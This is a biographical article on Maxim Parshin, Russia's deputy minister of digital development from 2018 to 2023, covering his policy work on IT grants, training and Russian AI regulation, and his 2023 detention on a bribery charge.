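# Maxim Parshin, Russia's deputy minister of digital development from 2018 to 2023

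## Education, early career and appointment in 2018

Maxim Viktorovich Parshin was a Russian deputy minister of digital development, communications and mass media from August 2018 until 2023. His duties included support for Russian IT companies and the training of IT staff. Investigators detained him in July 2023 on a bribery charge, and by 6 September the news agency Interfax had described him as the ministry's former deputy head in *Russian Digital Ministry to change procedure for issuance of grants* (2023).

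### The ministry and the rank of deputy minister

The Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (Mintsifry, or the digital ministry) is the federal body responsible for telecommunications, the media and the post. President Vladimir Putin added digital development to the communications ministry's portfolio in May 2018, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Order to Restructure Government Ministries* (2018). Parshin arrived three months later.

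A deputy minister runs part of a ministry's work under the minister. The prime minister appoints deputy ministers by signing a government order. The Russian Government's *О заместителе Министра науки и высшего образования Российской Федерации* (2018), a one-sentence order from December 2018, names a new deputy minister of science and higher education and releases him from his previous post. It does not describe his duties or explain why the government chose him. The procedure has not changed since. In May 2026, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed an order making Svetlana Karetskaya, then head of the digital ministry's economic and finance department, a deputy minister, as Interfax reported in *Russian Digital Ministry department head Karetskaya promoted to deputy minister* (2026).

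The digital ministry has several deputy ministers at once, each responsible for a different field. By October 2026 it had ten deputies and 19 departments, according to Kommersant's *РБК* (2026). The minister can move a field from one deputy to another. In December 2019 the then minister, Konstantin Noskov, moved import substitution (the replacement of foreign software with Russian products) from Aleksey Sokolov to Evgeny Kislyakov. According to the trade-fair site Sviaz Expo, which spells the name "Koslyakov", a ministry representative said the change would better involve the IT industry in the Digital Economy project, for which Kislyakov was already responsible.

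That project, also known as the Digital Economy programme, was how the state funded digital infrastructure, training, technology and related law-making during Parshin's term. In August 2018 the regions were still deciding who would be responsible for it. On 9 August the president of Tatarstan, a republic on the Volga, assigned officials to national and federal projects in 12 areas and put the republic's informatization minister in charge of the digital economy, as the Tatarstan Ministry of Informatization and Communication reported in *Roman Shaikhutdinov appointed an expert of Digital economy national project in Tatarstan* (2018). Parshin therefore joined the federal ministry while the programme was taking shape. In late 2019 Kislyakov, not Parshin, was in charge of the programme as a whole.

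### Small-business policy before 2018

A report from early July 2016 by the Tatarstan Ministry of Economy, *Strategy of SAB will create access to cheap and long-term money*, describes a Maxim Parshin as director of the department for small and medium business and competition at the federal Ministry of Economic Development. He was speaking at the Central Russian Economic Forum about the government's new strategy for small and medium-sized firms.

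The government had approved that strategy a month earlier. It aimed to raise such firms' share of Russian GDP from 20 to 40 per cent by 2030. The Ministry of Economic Development and the SME Corporation, a state company that supports small business, were the two main bodies responsible for carrying it out. At the forum Parshin emphasised cheap, long-term finance. The strategy provided for more microfinance (very small loans), a national system of guarantees for small firms, leasing, and factoring, in which a firm sells its unpaid invoices for immediate cash.

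The Perm Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Минэкономразвития выделил четыре главных принципа развития предпринимательства*, apparently from later that summer, reports that he spoke at a forum in Kazan under the same job title. He said that Russia had never before had a small-business document of this standing. His ministry and the SME Corporation were drafting a shorter-term "priority project" to accompany it, and planned to submit the project to a presidential council in the autumn. He said the project had to set a few clear priorities because money, administrative capacity and expertise were limited.

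The ministry's own project had four principles. "Do not hinder" meant lighter burdens and predictable conditions for firms, and "help" meant better state support and easier access to finance and property. "Involve" covered assistance to people starting a business. "Create opportunities" referred to a single network of information and services for entrepreneurs, which the ministry wanted in place by 2018.

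The same four slogans turn up a year later in the Kursk magazine Взгляд. Информация. Партнерство, in a report on the 2017 Central Russian Economic Forum. Here Maxim Viktorovich Parshin explains what "do not hinder" had amounted to in law over the previous year and a half:

- The state raised the income ceiling for the simplified tax system, a lighter regime for smaller firms, to 150 million roubles. Parshin challenged his audience to name another country with a ceiling above two million dollars.
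- It extended until 2021 a tax on assumed rather than actual income, which more than two million taxpayers used.
- Inspectors now had to issue a warning instead of a fine where a breach had caused no serious harm.
- Microenterprises, 95 per cent of the total by his count, were moving to a standard employment contract and simpler staff records.

Parshin said that almost all the inspectorates were imposing fewer fines and giving more warnings as a result. He was an official assessing his own side's reform, and the magazine printed no figures with his claim. Further bills were on the way. One dealt with social enterprises, and another would lift the 49 per cent cap on foreign companies' stakes in Russian small businesses if the foreign owner was also a small or medium-sized firm by Russian criteria. He expected that change to help high-technology business. A third would give small firms a permanent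 right to buy the state property they rented, including federal property.

The magazine doesn't give the speaker's job title, but the subject and slogans make it almost certain that he was the department director of 2016. He is also very likely the later deputy minister, because his first name, patronymic and surname all match those recorded for the deputy minister in the database OpenSanctions, and the two were senior federal officials only a year or so apart. None of these accounts says outright that the director moved to the digital ministry, or when he left his old department.

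### Appointment under Noskov, and the change of minister

Parshin was appointed in August 2018, according to Interfax's *Investigators asking court to arrest Deputy Digital Development Minister Parshin* (2023), which does not give the day or describe his education and earlier posts. The minister at the time was Konstantin Noskov, whose name the article misspells as "Nosikov". Noskov, an economist with a master's degree from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, had taken over the ministry on 18 May, so Parshin joined early in his tenure.

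Noskov remained minister until January 2020, when Dmitry Medvedev's government resigned and Mishustin formed a new one. His successor, Maksut Shadayev, had been vice president for digital platforms at the telecommunications company Rostelecom since 2018, according to Interfax's *State Duma approves Shadayev for Russian digital development minister* (2024). Parshin kept his post and served about three and a half of his five years as deputy minister under Shadayev. He was still presenting the ministry's policy in the spring of 2023, when his name and title appeared on a set of its slides about training skilled staff for the IT industry, dated 18 May (Parshin, *Подготовка квалифицированных кадров для ИТ-отрасли*, 2023). Investigators detained him less than two months later.

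## Work as deputy minister, including artificial intelligence

### Duties

On 13 July 2023, the week Parshin was detained, Interfax published the fullest public list of his duties. It reported that he was responsible for developing information technology, creating favourable conditions for Russian IT companies and training staff for the digital economy. He also handled the revenue the ministry collected and its share of the federal budget, from which it supported the IT industry. The organisations he oversaw included four telecommunications universities, in Moscow, St Petersburg, Siberia and the Volga region.

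It is uncertain when Parshin took on each field, because the orders dividing work among the deputies between 2018 and 2023 are not publicly traceable. In December 2019, two fields close to his later work still belonged to Kislyakov. Noskov, dissatisfied with the results of import substitution, had just given Kislyakov that field, a ministry source told the newspaper Vedomosti, according to Sviaz Expo's *Evgeny Kislyakov to supervise import substitution in ICT sector* (2019). In April 2021, Parshin spoke for the ministry on internet governance, which is not on the 2023 list. By September 2022, he was presenting support schemes for IT companies.

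Later appointments suggest how broad the job was. In December 2023 the government made Sergei Kuchushev a deputy minister for IT industry policy, including support for Russian software and government agencies' switch to it, according to Interfax's *Former Yandex, Ozon manager Kuchushev appointed Russian Deputy Digital Development Minister* (2023). His duties also included the training of IT workers, according to Interfax's *Russian Deputy Digital Minister Kuchushev resigns* (2026). Karetskaya took on finance when she was promoted in 2026. Interfax reported that she had been a department head since August 2020, so she presumably answered to Parshin for nearly three years.

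### Grants and loans for IT companies

The Russian Foundation for the Development of Information Technologies (RFRIT) administered IT grants, which are state money for companies that develop or adopt Russian software. The funding came from Digital Technologies, part of the Digital Economy programme. Its official goal was to create, mainly from Russian developments, "end-to-end" technologies, meaning ones usable across many industries.

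In July 2021 RFRIT opened contests for grants totalling 3.8 billion roubles, according to *Russian Foundation for the Development of Information Technologies starts submitting applications* (2021), by Tatarstan's Ministry of Digital Development. Developers of software and hardware systems could ask for 20 million to 300 million roubles, and companies introducing digital products could also apply.

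In March 2022 the digital ministry introduced a preliminary selection of IT projects for grants. According to ICT.Moscow's *Ministry of Digital Development Launches Application Form for Pre-Selection of IT Projects* (2022), applicants filled in a form on the public services portal, the website Russians use to deal with state agencies. RFRIT, the Skolkovo Foundation and a fund for small innovative firms were to award the grants, but at first only RFRIT was open to applicants. The state had set aside 7.5 billion roubles for the year, and the ministry expected to increase that significantly. The initial amount was about twice the sum in RFRIT's 2021 contests, but the comparison is loose because the other two foundations may have shared the 2022 money.

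By July 2023, start-ups could get grants of up to 20 million roubles, software developers up to 500 million, and companies introducing Russian IT products up to 6 billion. These figures are from WN Hub's *The Ministry of Finance partially suspends the issuance of IT grants* (2023), a games-industry report whose English title mistakenly names the finance ministry instead of the digital ministry.

From 2022, very large projects to replace foreign software had their own procedure. These projects originated in industrial competence centres, where big customers from one industry work out which products they need to replace. The first round supported 32 projects with 19.9 billion roubles, an average of about 620 million each, and customers had to pay at least half the cost, according to www1.ru's *Выдачу грантов для импортозамещения ПО могут возобновить во втором квартале 2025 года* (2025).

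For example, the presidium of the Government Commission on Digital Development, a body above the ministry, approved six such projects in agriculture in 2022. By the following summer, two had received a total of 383 million roubles, three were still in the process of getting budget money, and the customer was paying for the sixth. These details come from the Higher School of Economics' bulletin on digital technology in government (July 2023). So the commission endorsed the large projects, while RFRIT ran the ordinary contests. None of these accounts describes Parshin choosing winners.

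RFRIT also helped companies sell products they had already developed. In September 2022 Parshin said that it could repay up to 1 million roubles of a company's spending on internet advertising for Russian IT products, according to WN Hub's *RFRIT has started accepting applications for co-financing advertising of Russian IT products* (2022). The scheme had 1.5 billion roubles, enough to give 1,500 companies the maximum amount, and covered six advertising platforms, including Yandex and VKontakte. It was then a pilot, with a full launch due in October.

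Under another scheme, RFRIT compensated software companies for income they gave up when they supplied Russian products to small and medium-sized firms, according to a 2022 letter from Russia's Ministry of Finance. According to the same letter, IT companies also paid lower social-insurance contributions if a large enough share of their income came from IT work.

Unlike a grant, a preferential loan has to be repaid, but the company pays less than the market rate of interest and the state pays the bank the difference. Parshin said at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum that "a good large game project" had received such a loan for 400 million roubles, WN Hub reported.

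### Training and the 2023 workforce figures

Parshin's slides of 18 May 2023 describe four main ways of training more IT staff, each for a different group:

- **School pupils.** "Code of the Future" taught programming to pupils in grades 8 to 11. It enrolled 130,000 in 2022. A course had four modules of at least 36 academic hours each, and pupils could take it online or at one of about 5,000 sites. Nearly half learned Python, and 69 per cent chose the beginners' level.
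- **University applicants.** The state set targets for admissions to IT degrees, using proposals from the digital ministry, the regions and large employers. Universities had admitted 343,000 students since 2019, and the plan was to reach 500,000 by 2024.
- **Students already at university.** "Digital departments" at 114 universities offered extra IT programmes and took in more than 110,000 students in 2022.
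- **Adults.** "Digital Professions" subsidised retraining. The state paid the whole fee for registered unemployed and disabled people, three quarters for some other unemployed people and parents of small children, and half for groups such as students and public-sector workers. It trained 4,600 people in 2021 and 18,900 in 2022.

Most of these numbers are enrolments, so they do not show how many people finished a course or went on to work in IT. Only the adult scheme, by far the smallest, has a count of people trained. Funding was also less secure than the targets suggest. A fifth project, which had given 43.7 per cent of schools and colleges free access to digital teaching materials, had no funding for 2023.

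The slides set out plans for the four universities under the ministry to attract IT companies as partners, export IT education and teach more courses on Russian software.

In April 2023 Parshin said that the number of people employed in IT had risen by 12 per cent in 2022 to 761,000, and that their pay had risen by 19 per cent to twice the level in other industries, according to RUSSOFT's *Number of Russia's IT industry employees rises by 12% in 2022* (2023). His May slides include the same figures, credited to calculations by the Higher School of Economics using data from Rosstat, the state statistics service.

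The 12 per cent rise was from December 2021, when the industry had 682,000 employees, to December 2022. About four fifths of the increase had come by the end of April, when employment reached 745,000. It slipped to 733,000 in July and then recovered. The annual average rose slightly more, by about 13 per cent, so Parshin's choice of months did not exaggerate the growth. The figures cover only companies whose main business is software, IT services or data processing, so they exclude programmers who work for banks or factories.

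Average monthly pay in the IT industry rose by 19 per cent, from about 114,200 roubles in 2021 to 135,500 in 2022. Pay across the whole economy rose by 13.5 per cent, from about 56,500 to 64,200 roubles, so much of the increase in IT reflected a general rise in wages. Neither percentage is adjusted for inflation. IT workers already earned twice the national average in 2021.

### Who led on artificial intelligence

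Interfax's list of Parshin's duties includes neither AI nor experimental legal regimes. His ten training slides from May 2023 do not mention AI either, although they cover topics ranging from game development to competitive programming.

The Ministry of Economic Development, where Parshin had very probably worked before 2018, was the lead ministry for AI during his term. In October 2019 one of its deputy ministers, Oksana Tarasenko, gave a presentation to an expert panel called "Artificial intelligence: first steps". Her slides began with the basics, including a warning that the English word "intelligence" is closer to "the ability to act reasonably" than to "intellect".

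By December 2020 the ministry was running a federal AI project. Rustam Tikhonov, head of its strategic development and innovation department, described the project at a conference at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, according to MGIMO's *AI Global Dimension* (2021). The project had six parts: research, legal regulation, software, data, hardware, and training combined with public awareness.

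The digital ministry took part in the same conference, but the ministry's speaker was Natalia Babekina, deputy director of its international cooperation department. She wanted countries to coordinate on AI under the United Nations and suggested, as a place to develop standards, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology.

Four months later, Parshin made a very similar proposal about the internet. At the Russian Internet Governance Forum on 7 April 2021, he called for a global pact on internet governance and a UN body to develop legal rules and standards for it, as reported in Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ's *World consensus essential for internet governance* (2021). He thought the ITU was the most suitable platform. Jovan Kurbalija of DiploFoundation, who moderated the session, suggested looking for common ground between countries instead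 of counting rival models.

The next session that day was on AI and ethics. The programme in the Russian Internet Governance Forum's *RIGF* (2021) lists speakers from Microsoft, Sberbank, the Council of Europe and several Russian research institutions, but not Parshin or anyone else from the digital ministry.

Parshin's closest connection with AI was probably through funding. The "end-to-end" technologies in the Digital Economy programme included AI, so AI developers could in principle apply to RFRIT for grants. That would make him one of the officials responsible for funding the technology, though it would not make him responsible for regulating it.

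### How an experimental legal regime works

An experimental legal regime lets named participants test a technology under relaxed rules for a limited time. Its legal basis is Federal Law No. 258-FZ of 31 July 2020, which parliament followed with an amending law in 2021, according to *Regulatory*, an overview of Russian AI policy. The law covers digital innovation in general, and AI is one of its main uses.

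Suppose a company wants to test a vehicle with nobody at the wheel, but the traffic rules are written for vehicles with drivers. The company identifies the rules that prevent the test and sends a proposal to the Ministry of Economic Development. The proposal has to explain what the company would test, where and for how long, which rules would not apply, and how the company would limit the risks to other people. The ministry then consults the field's regulators.

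If the proposal succeeds, the government, or the central bank in financial markets, approves a programme for the regime. Only participants admitted to the programme can use the exemptions. The 2020 law allowed a regime to last up to three years, with a possible one-year extension. Officials monitor the test and use the results to decide whether the general rules should change.

The Ministry of Economic Development was therefore the lead ministry here as well. It could consult the digital ministry as one of the regulators, for example on communications, but no known decision or speech connects Parshin with a particular regime.

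### The AI Ethics Code

The AI Ethics Code is soft law, meaning organisations agree to follow it but no court or regulator can enforce it as law. According to MGIMO, Sofia Zakharova of the presidential directorate for information technology said at the December 2020 conference that work on the code had begun on President Putin's instructions. The AI Alliance, an association of Russian companies, wrote the code with academics and with support from the Ministry of Economic Development, according to DataGuidance.

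A group of large Russian companies signed the code in late October 2021, and eight more joined soon afterwards at the AI Journey conference, Kommersant reported on 25 November 2021. Until then, only three Russian companies, including Sberbank and Yandex, had rules of this kind. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko spoke for the government at the signing, according to HSE University, which helped develop the code and also signed it.

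The AI Alliance's *Code of Ethics* (2021) covers the design, testing, introduction and use of AI wherever Russian law and technical regulations do not already apply. It applies only to civilian systems, and particular industries can add more detailed rules. Its principles include respect for human autonomy, compliance with the law, non-discrimination and risk assessment.

Joining AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* (2023) is voluntary. Each signatory is added to a register of participants and appoints an ethics officer or sets up its own ethics commission. A central commission oversees the code. Participants can also develop guidelines and collect examples of good and bad practice. A company therefore has someone to consult about difficult cases, but it faces no legal penalty under the code if it ignores the advice.

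Supporters thought this was the right way to start. At the April 2021 forum, Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank called self-regulation and ethical principles the most reasonable approach and said that 30 major AI developers already had codes, according to the Coordination Center. He was helping to write the Russian code, and Sberbank was itself a developer that would otherwise have faced binding rules. The moderator, Anna Abramova of MGIMO, spoke of the need to balance regulation with technological progress.

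The main objection is that a voluntary code does little for someone whom an AI system has harmed. Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe had said at the MGIMO conference that courts do not use non-binding ethical standards to protect people, and that the standards give businesses no legal protection either. In July 2023 the Higher School of Economics' bulletin, using the Russian code as its example, welcomed self-regulation but argued that only state regulation would allow full control over how organisations used AI. It added that the state needed such rules before it brought AI into its own work.

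Parshin's part in this debate is undocumented. His known public remarks from 2021 to 2023 are about internet governance, advertising subsidies, loans, staff and pay, not AI regulation or the code, so his position on soft law is unknown. He may have discussed the subject at industry events, but no such statement is traceable.

In late June 2023, about two weeks before Parshin's detention, the digital ministry said it was preparing an AI bill that would balance safety against economic efficiency. The bulletin attributes this to the ministry and does not mention Parshin, so it does not establish his own position. Another deputy minister, Grigoriy Borisenko, presented the voluntary code at a UN session on ethics in the information society, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders TalkX*.

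By 2025 more than 900 organisations had signed the code, according to Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice*. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, still treated soft law and experimental legal regimes as parts of the Russian approach. Binding rules may be added. In February 2026 the government was drafting a framework AI law aimed at sensitive fields such as healthcare, education, the courts and public safety, with no new requirements for commercial companies for the time being, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). In November 2026 Shadayev said that the digital ministry had created a council to develop common practices for companies that use AI to write code (CNews, 2026).

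## The bribery case and the end of his time in office

### Detention and house arrest

On 13 July 2023 the Investigative Committee, the Russian federal body that investigates serious crimes, confirmed that it had detained Parshin. Its spokeswoman, Svetlana Petrenko, told Interfax only that the committee suspected him of "a corruption crime". The press service of Moscow's Basmanny District Court said investigators had charged him with taking a large bribe and wanted the court to hold him in custody until 12 September. The digital ministry said it was giving law enforcement "all necessary assistance".

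The court refused the request the same day and put Parshin under house arrest until 12 September, according to Interfax's *Prosecutors contest court's refusal to remand Russian Deputy Minister Parshin in custody*, published on 17 July. It did the same with a second defendant, the businessman Alexander Monosov, whom investigators had charged with giving the bribe. The ruling did not decide whether either man was guilty.

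Prosecutors also wanted Parshin in custody and appealed on 14 July. The Moscow City Court was to hear the appeal but had not yet set a date.

That appeal is the last confirmed step in the case. Its result is unconfirmed, as are Parshin's plea, his lawyers' arguments, the outcome of any trial and his present situation. More than three years have passed, so a court may have reached a verdict. The confirmed facts support describing Parshin as a former official whom investigators charged with taking a bribe, but not as convicted or cleared.

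### What investigators say he did

The exact charges were still unknown on 17 July. The newspaper Kommersant reported the best-known detail, that Parshin was caught red-handed. Meduza's *Russia’s Deputy Minister for Digital Development arrested for taking large bribe* traces this to a single unnamed government source. Neither Petrenko nor the court's press service repeated the claim in their statements to Interfax.

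The size of the bribe is even less certain. On 19 July, the games-industry site WN Hub put it at 3.5 million roubles without giving a source. The site also said Parshin was detained "last Friday", which would be 14 July, a day after the court put him under house arrest. The figure may still be right, but it needs confirmation from the court or the investigators.

Russia's Criminal Code grades bribes by size. In 2023, a bribe above 150,000 roubles was "large", and one above 1 million was "especially large" and carried heavier penalties. WN Hub's figure of 3.5 million would fall in the higher grade. The English reports describe a "large" or "large-scale" bribe, but the term may not have its strict legal meaning there, so the wording neither confirms nor rules out WN Hub's figure.

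It is also unclear what the alleged bribe was for. The court, the Investigative Committee and the ministry did not link it to IT grants in their statements, although Parshin supervised the award of those grants and the ministry stopped new ones in response to his detention.

### Leaving the ministry

Parshin lost his post within about two months of his detention. Interfax still called him a deputy minister on 17 July but by 6 September called him the former deputy head of the ministry, so he probably left between those dates. The order removing him and the reason it gave are unconfirmed.

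### The grant suspension and the audit

The digital ministry suspended new IT grants in July. It said it would audit the 2022 and 2023 awards and cancel any project whose "100% purity" was in doubt, Interfax later reported. A company could therefore lose its grant without proof of wrongdoing.

Interfax describes a general halt to new awards. WN Hub, however, reports that the ministry stopped taking applications from start-ups and software developers but still accepted them from companies introducing Russian IT products, which could ask for the largest sums. Both accounts could be true if the ministry let these companies apply but made no awards. WN Hub also reports that the ministry was checking its own employees and the grants issued by RFRIT, the foundation running the scheme.

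On 6 September Shadayev, the digital minister, told reporters that the audit was still going on and would finish at the end of September or in mid-October. The ministry would award no grants until then. (The opening line of Interfax's English report makes the same slip as WN Hub's title and names the finance ministry.)

The ministry's audit of its own decisions had so far found no violations. "I can't say that we have found places where abuse is possible," Shadayev said. The finding has limited bearing on the criminal case. Such an audit can show whether officials followed the procedure for an award, but a bribe need not leave any trace in the paperwork, and this one may have had nothing to do with grants.

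Shadayev had nevertheless already decided to change the rules. He wanted more companies to take part, less paperwork, and more openness about how the ministry made decisions. He also wanted to remove stages at which one person or one expert could influence the result, though he did not say whom he had in mind. This aim is slightly at odds with his remark about abuse, since a procedure that one person can sway is open to abuse even if nobody has yet abused it. The changes would require amendments to the regulations, and he set no deadline for them.

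The audit's final result and the date when grants resumed are not established. According to the title of a 2025 www1.ru report, grants for replacing foreign software might resume in the second quarter of that year, so at least some grants were on hold well after the audit was due to end. This could have been the same suspension or a later one.

Grants were available again by the spring of 2026 at the latest. On 26 March, RFRIT's grant scheme opened a new selection of "particularly significant projects", meant to help replace foreign software, as Tatarstan's Ministry of Economy reported in *A new selection of particularly significant projects applying for grants* (2026). Applicants had to submit far fewer documents than before. Once a project received "particularly significant" status, the company had three months to prepare its detailed technical specification, schedule and budget, longer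 than in earlier rounds. These changes fit Shadayev's promise to reduce the burden on applicants, but they were new in 2026, so they may have little to do with the review that followed Parshin's detention.

### Who took over his work

On 20 December 2023, five months after the detention, the government published its order appointing Sergei Kuchushev as deputy minister for IT industry policy. According to Interfax, his responsibilities include support for Russian software, the accreditation of IT companies, the register of Russian software and a digital transformation strategy.

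Kuchushev was a lawyer from the industry he would now support. He had spent more than 13 years at the technology company Yandex, where he rose from legal consultant to acting director of legal affairs and ran a department for industry legislation and tax. He then handled government relations for the online retailer Ozon and Vostok Investments, a holding company that backs large IT businesses.

Interfax does not describe Kuchushev as Parshin's successor. Their published duties overlap on support for IT companies and, by 2026, on training, but Kuchushev's do not include the ministry's budget or its four universities. It is unclear who was responsible for the IT portfolio between July and December 2023.

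Kuchushev left in May 2026. Interfax reported on 28 May that Mishustin had signed an order dismissing him at his own request. He stayed on as an adviser to the minister on IT industry taxation. In the ministry's press release, he said the achievements of his two and a half years included preserving and expanding benefits for Russian IT companies and their staff, and replacing foreign software in key parts of the economy.
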